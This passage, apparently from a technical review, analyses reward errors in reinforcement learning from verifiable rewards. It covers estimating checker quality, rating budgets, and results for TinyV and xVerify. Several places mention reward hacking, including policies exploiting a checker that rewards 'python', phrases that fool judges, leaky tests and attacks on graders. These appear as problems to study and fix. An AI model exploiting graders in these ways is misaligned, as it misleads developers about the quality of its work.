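Penalties and filters don't correct errors in the reward, but a developer can pay to remove some of them with more careful raters, a better checker or corrected answer keys. How much this is worth depends on how bad the current reward is, so it makes sense to measure that first.

### Measuring J

To estimate $J$, a developer samples outputs from the current policy, gets a trusted judge to label each one right or wrong, and counts how many of each the checker passes. Suppose it passes 160 of 200 right outputs and 60 of 200 wrong ones. The true positive rate (the share of right outputs that pass) is 0.8 and the false positive rate is 0.3, so $J$ is 0.5. Its standard error is

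$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{200}+\frac{0.3\times0.7}{200}}\approx0.043,$$

which gives a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 0.58. Halving the interval takes four times as many labels.

Estimating $J$ is harder when correct outputs are rare. If 10% of the policy's outputs are correct, a random sample of 400 includes only about 40 correct ones, and the standard error rises to 0.07.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for $J$. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared many answer checkers with human labels. On one set of mathematics answers, the rule-based checker from the DeepSeek-Math project was 79.8% accurate, but most of the answers were wrong, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored about the same. The checker's F1 score, which gives no credit for correct rejections, was 11.7%. Together with the other checkers' results, this implies that it accepted fewer than one in ten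 of the correct answers, so its $J$ was below 0.1.

An estimate of $J$ applies only to the mix of outputs in the sample, and training changes that mix. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria the policy newly got credit for, the share it hadn't met grew from 39% to 65% during training. In another run, which used the policy's majority answer as the answer key, the reward's accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps while the training reward kept rising. Few studies have measured this drift for checkers with a trusted answer key, so Gupta and Joshi call it a hypothesis in that case. They recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

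With only 200 outputs of each kind, the difference between two estimates of $J$ has a standard error of about 0.06, so a fall of less than about 0.12 could easily be chance. Even if none of the 200 wrong outputs uses a particular trick, up to 1.5% of all wrong outputs could still use it. It is therefore worth reading the wrong outputs that pass, as well as counting them, to see what they have in common.

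### Many cheap ratings or fewer careful ones?

With a fixed budget, a developer can buy many noisy ratings or fewer accurate ones. Timor and colleagues analyse this choice for REINFORCE on tasks with $H$ steps and an independent, zero-average error in the reward at each step. When the update averages over $K$ sampled runs, its variance satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat g]\;\le\;\mathrm{Var}[\hat g]_{\text{no noise}}+\frac{\sigma^2HW^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

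Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each reward error, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. $W^2$ is the largest squared length of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ at any step of a run, averaged over runs. In the proof, each reward error multiplies a discounted sum of these gradients up to that step. The discounting limits the length of that sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the longest gradient. The errors are independent, so their $H$ variances add, and averaging over $K$ runs divides the total by $K$.

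Now let $c$ be the cost of rating one run, and $\sigma^2(c)$ the noise variance at that price. A budget of $B$ pays for $K=B/c$ runs, which makes the noise term proportional to $c\,\sigma^2(c)/B$. The best price is therefore the one that minimises

$$\Phi(c)=c\,\sigma^2(c).$$

By this rule, paying twice as much per rating is worthwhile only if it more than halves the noise variance. Averaging two independent raters exactly halves it, so doing so neither helps nor hurts. If some noise remains at any price $c$ and the rest falls in proportion to $1/c$, the cheapest ratings are best. If the variance falls linearly to zero at some maximum price, ratings near the lowest or highest price are good, and half the maximum is the worst price to pay.

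$\Phi$ includes only the noise and cost of rating, but sampling outputs from the policy also adds variance, and producing each output has a cost. For tasks with one reward per output, the variance of an update is proportional to $V+\sigma^2$ under the approximation used earlier, where $V$ is the variance of the true reward. If each output costs $g$ to produce, the quantity to minimise is $(g+c)(V+\sigma^2(c))$.

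Suppose $V=1$, a quick rating costs 1 dollar and has a noise variance of 4, and a careful rating costs 5 dollars and has a noise variance of 0.7.

| What the calculation includes | Quick ratings | Careful ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating cost and rating noise | 1 × 4 = 4 | 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 |
| Also the variance of the true reward | 1 × 5 = 5 | 5 × 1.7 = 8.5 |
| Also 10 dollars to produce each output | 11 × 5 = 55 | 15 × 1.7 = 25.5 |

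Careful ratings are better value if we count only the noise. They are worse value once we also count the variance of the true reward, because the same money covers only a fifth as many outputs. They become better value again if outputs are expensive, with a break-even point just over 1 dollar per output. Careful rating is therefore more likely to be worth its cost for an agent's long runs than for short answers.

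The same calculation gives the best number of independent ratings to average for each output, which is $\sqrt{g\sigma^2/V}$ if each rating costs 1 dollar. For the quick ratings, this is about six when an output costs 10 dollars and two when it costs 1 dollar.

All this assumes that the errors average zero. Timor and colleagues show that if they don't, the expected squared error of the update is its variance plus the squared length of the gradient of the average bias. Only the variance shrinks with more runs, so bias matters more as the budget grows. In the example without production costs, a budget of $B$ dollars gives a squared error of $5/B$ with quick ratings and $8.5/B$ with careful ones, in suitable units. If the quick ratings also have a bias that adds 0.004 to the squared error, they are still better with 500 dollars (0.014 against 0.017) but much worse with 5,000 dollars (0.005 against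 0.0017).

Timor and colleagues did not test this trade-off by training a policy. The TED talk experiment gives some support for collecting more ratings rather than cleaner ones when ratings are noisy but informative, since clean scores for the same 800 translations were hardly better than human ratings.

### What have better checkers gained?

For automatic checks with random errors, the number of answers needed is roughly proportional to $1/J^2$ when the policy is right about half the time. A checker that makes training 6% more expensive therefore pays for itself if it raises $J$ by 3%, for example from 0.80 to just over 0.82.

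Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, tested a checker with about that overhead. They first collected 226,000 answers to mathematics problems that a common rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, had rejected. Two language models both judged 38.5% of these answers correct, and a manual check of 200 of those found only one mistake. (The paper's abstract describes this as 38% of the model's responses, but it is a share of the rejected ones.)

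The false rejections also hid useful training examples. Early in training on hard problems, Prime Verifier rejected every answer to about half of the questions, while the language models did so for only 35%. GRPO therefore got no training signal from about 15% of the questions, even though some of the sampled answers to them were correct.

TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks only the answers Prime Verifier rejects. Xu and colleagues trained each of two policies with and without TinyV on 5,000 problems known to cause false rejections. They also trained each policy on 5,000 problems with easily checked answers, using only the rule-based checker. The table shows accuracy on three ordinary benchmarks and on their own set of hard-to-check problems.

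| Policy and training | Hard to check | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, easily checked problems | 53.0% | 72.6% | 38.6% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
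| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, easily checked problems | 55.8% | 78.0% | 56.6% | 36.1% | 56.6% |

TinyV raised the averages by 2.6 and 2.8 points, mostly through gains on the hard-to-check problems. On the other three benchmarks, the average gains were only 0.2 and 1.6 points, and the 4.8-point gain on AMC amounts to four questions. The gains would probably be even smaller on training problems that cause fewer false rejections.

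The grading makes these figures harder to interpret. Prime Verifier graded the three ordinary benchmarks, so it could have marked down the TinyV-trained policies for using formats that TinyV had accepted. A language model graded the hard-to-check problems, which avoids the format problem, but it may share some of TinyV's mistakes because TinyV learned from labels written by language models.

Choosing problems with easily checked answers can take fewer resources than making the reward cleaner. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this did as well as TinyV on average across the three ordinary benchmarks, but scored 13 points lower on hard-to-check problems.

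Rechecking rejections can only add passes, so it can't reduce false positives and may increase them. Suppose the rule-based checker rejects 20% of correct answers and passes no wrong ones, and the second checker recovers 90% of the rejected correct answers. $J$ then rises by 0.18 minus the share of wrong answers that the second checker passes, so it doesn't improve if that share is 18% or more. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's own false positive rate is unreported.

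Higher accuracy may also bring little improvement in training. On a test with four kinds of question, the 7-billion-parameter version of xVerify was 97.5% accurate, and Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, was 65.9% accurate. Much of this gap came from multiple-choice and classification questions, for which Math-Verify is poorly suited, and on mathematics alone the figures were 96.4% and 86.7%. Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify as the reward improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points. They also note that policies learned to put their answers in the format Math-Verify expects. A better checker then has fewer mistakes to correct.

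Training with a bad enough judge can harm a policy. Gupta and Joshi cite VerifyBench, a benchmark in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it. If a judge is 81% accurate on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its $J$ is 0.62, and random errors at that level should only slow learning. The decline suggests that the judges' errors were not random, or that their accuracy was lower on the policy's own answers. There is no reason to treat 81% or 92% as a general threshold.

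Other results in the review suggest that the choice of checker matters. Backing up a rule-based checker with a language model added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, the policy's best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter checker and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

Repairing specific faults can be much cheaper than replacing the checker. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated procedure that fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. In a study where the policy itself generated most of the answer keys, buying correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers targeted specific problems rather than choosing them at random.

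A repair can remove many errors without improving the policy. In Zhang's study of leaky Python tests, fixing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the false positives. But those false positives had hardly affected performance on new problems, so there was little to gain from fixing the tests.

### Matching the remedy to the error

Gupta and Joshi mainly conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. By structure, they mostly mean whether the policy can learn to trigger the error. For a given kind of error, the rate affects how much damage it does. This fits the finding that Qwen2.5-7B learned with 40% of questions flipped, while the policies collapsed when the checker rewarded "python".

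However, those results come from different tasks and algorithms, and the clearest direct comparison, by Egashira and colleagues, used a single arithmetic task with planted errors. The error rate also matters a lot in some settings, as it did with Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys. The evidence therefore supports looking for exploitable errors first more than it supports ignoring other errors.

The review also lists the errors on which researchers have tested each remedy. The table gives a shortened version.

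| Remedy | Errors in the tests | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting for known error rates | Random flips, rejected formats, real reward models | Failed on wrong keys taken from the model's own mistakes |
| Stronger checkers | False rejections by rules, exploited judges | Small gains in training, extra computation |
| Training judges to resist tricks | Phrases and symbols that fool a judge | One policy and judge, or no policy training |
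| Auditing data and tests | Wrong keys, leaky tests, exploits copied from training examples | Finds only what the audit covers |
| Securing the test environment | Attacks on graders | Separate work for each environment |
| Occasional use of a trusted judge | Planted errors that cause plateaus or collapse | Needed on 10% to 50% of steps, and the trigger remains |
| Combining several judges | Judges with correlated errors | No tests in reinforcement learning |

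A remedy that works on one type of error may fail on another. According to the review, no remedy has worked on random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

The training evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics and rarely with more than 32 billion parameters. With these models, a fair test of a better checker also needs a control run with random rewards. Gupta and Joshi say there are no training studies of checkers for agents yet, although Sumyk and Kosovan's study, which trained computer-use agents on a judge's corrected verdicts, seems to be one.

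The review mostly doesn't cover reward models fitted to human preferences. These models have a false positive rate only once a developer chooses a cut-off score, and a cut-off discards the differences between scores that drive the policy's updates. Ranking accuracy was also a poor guide in Shang and colleagues' experiments. To test whether cleaner preference labels are worth buying, a developer could fit one reward model to the existing labels and another to a cleaned sample of the same size, train the policy briefly with each, and have people compare the results.
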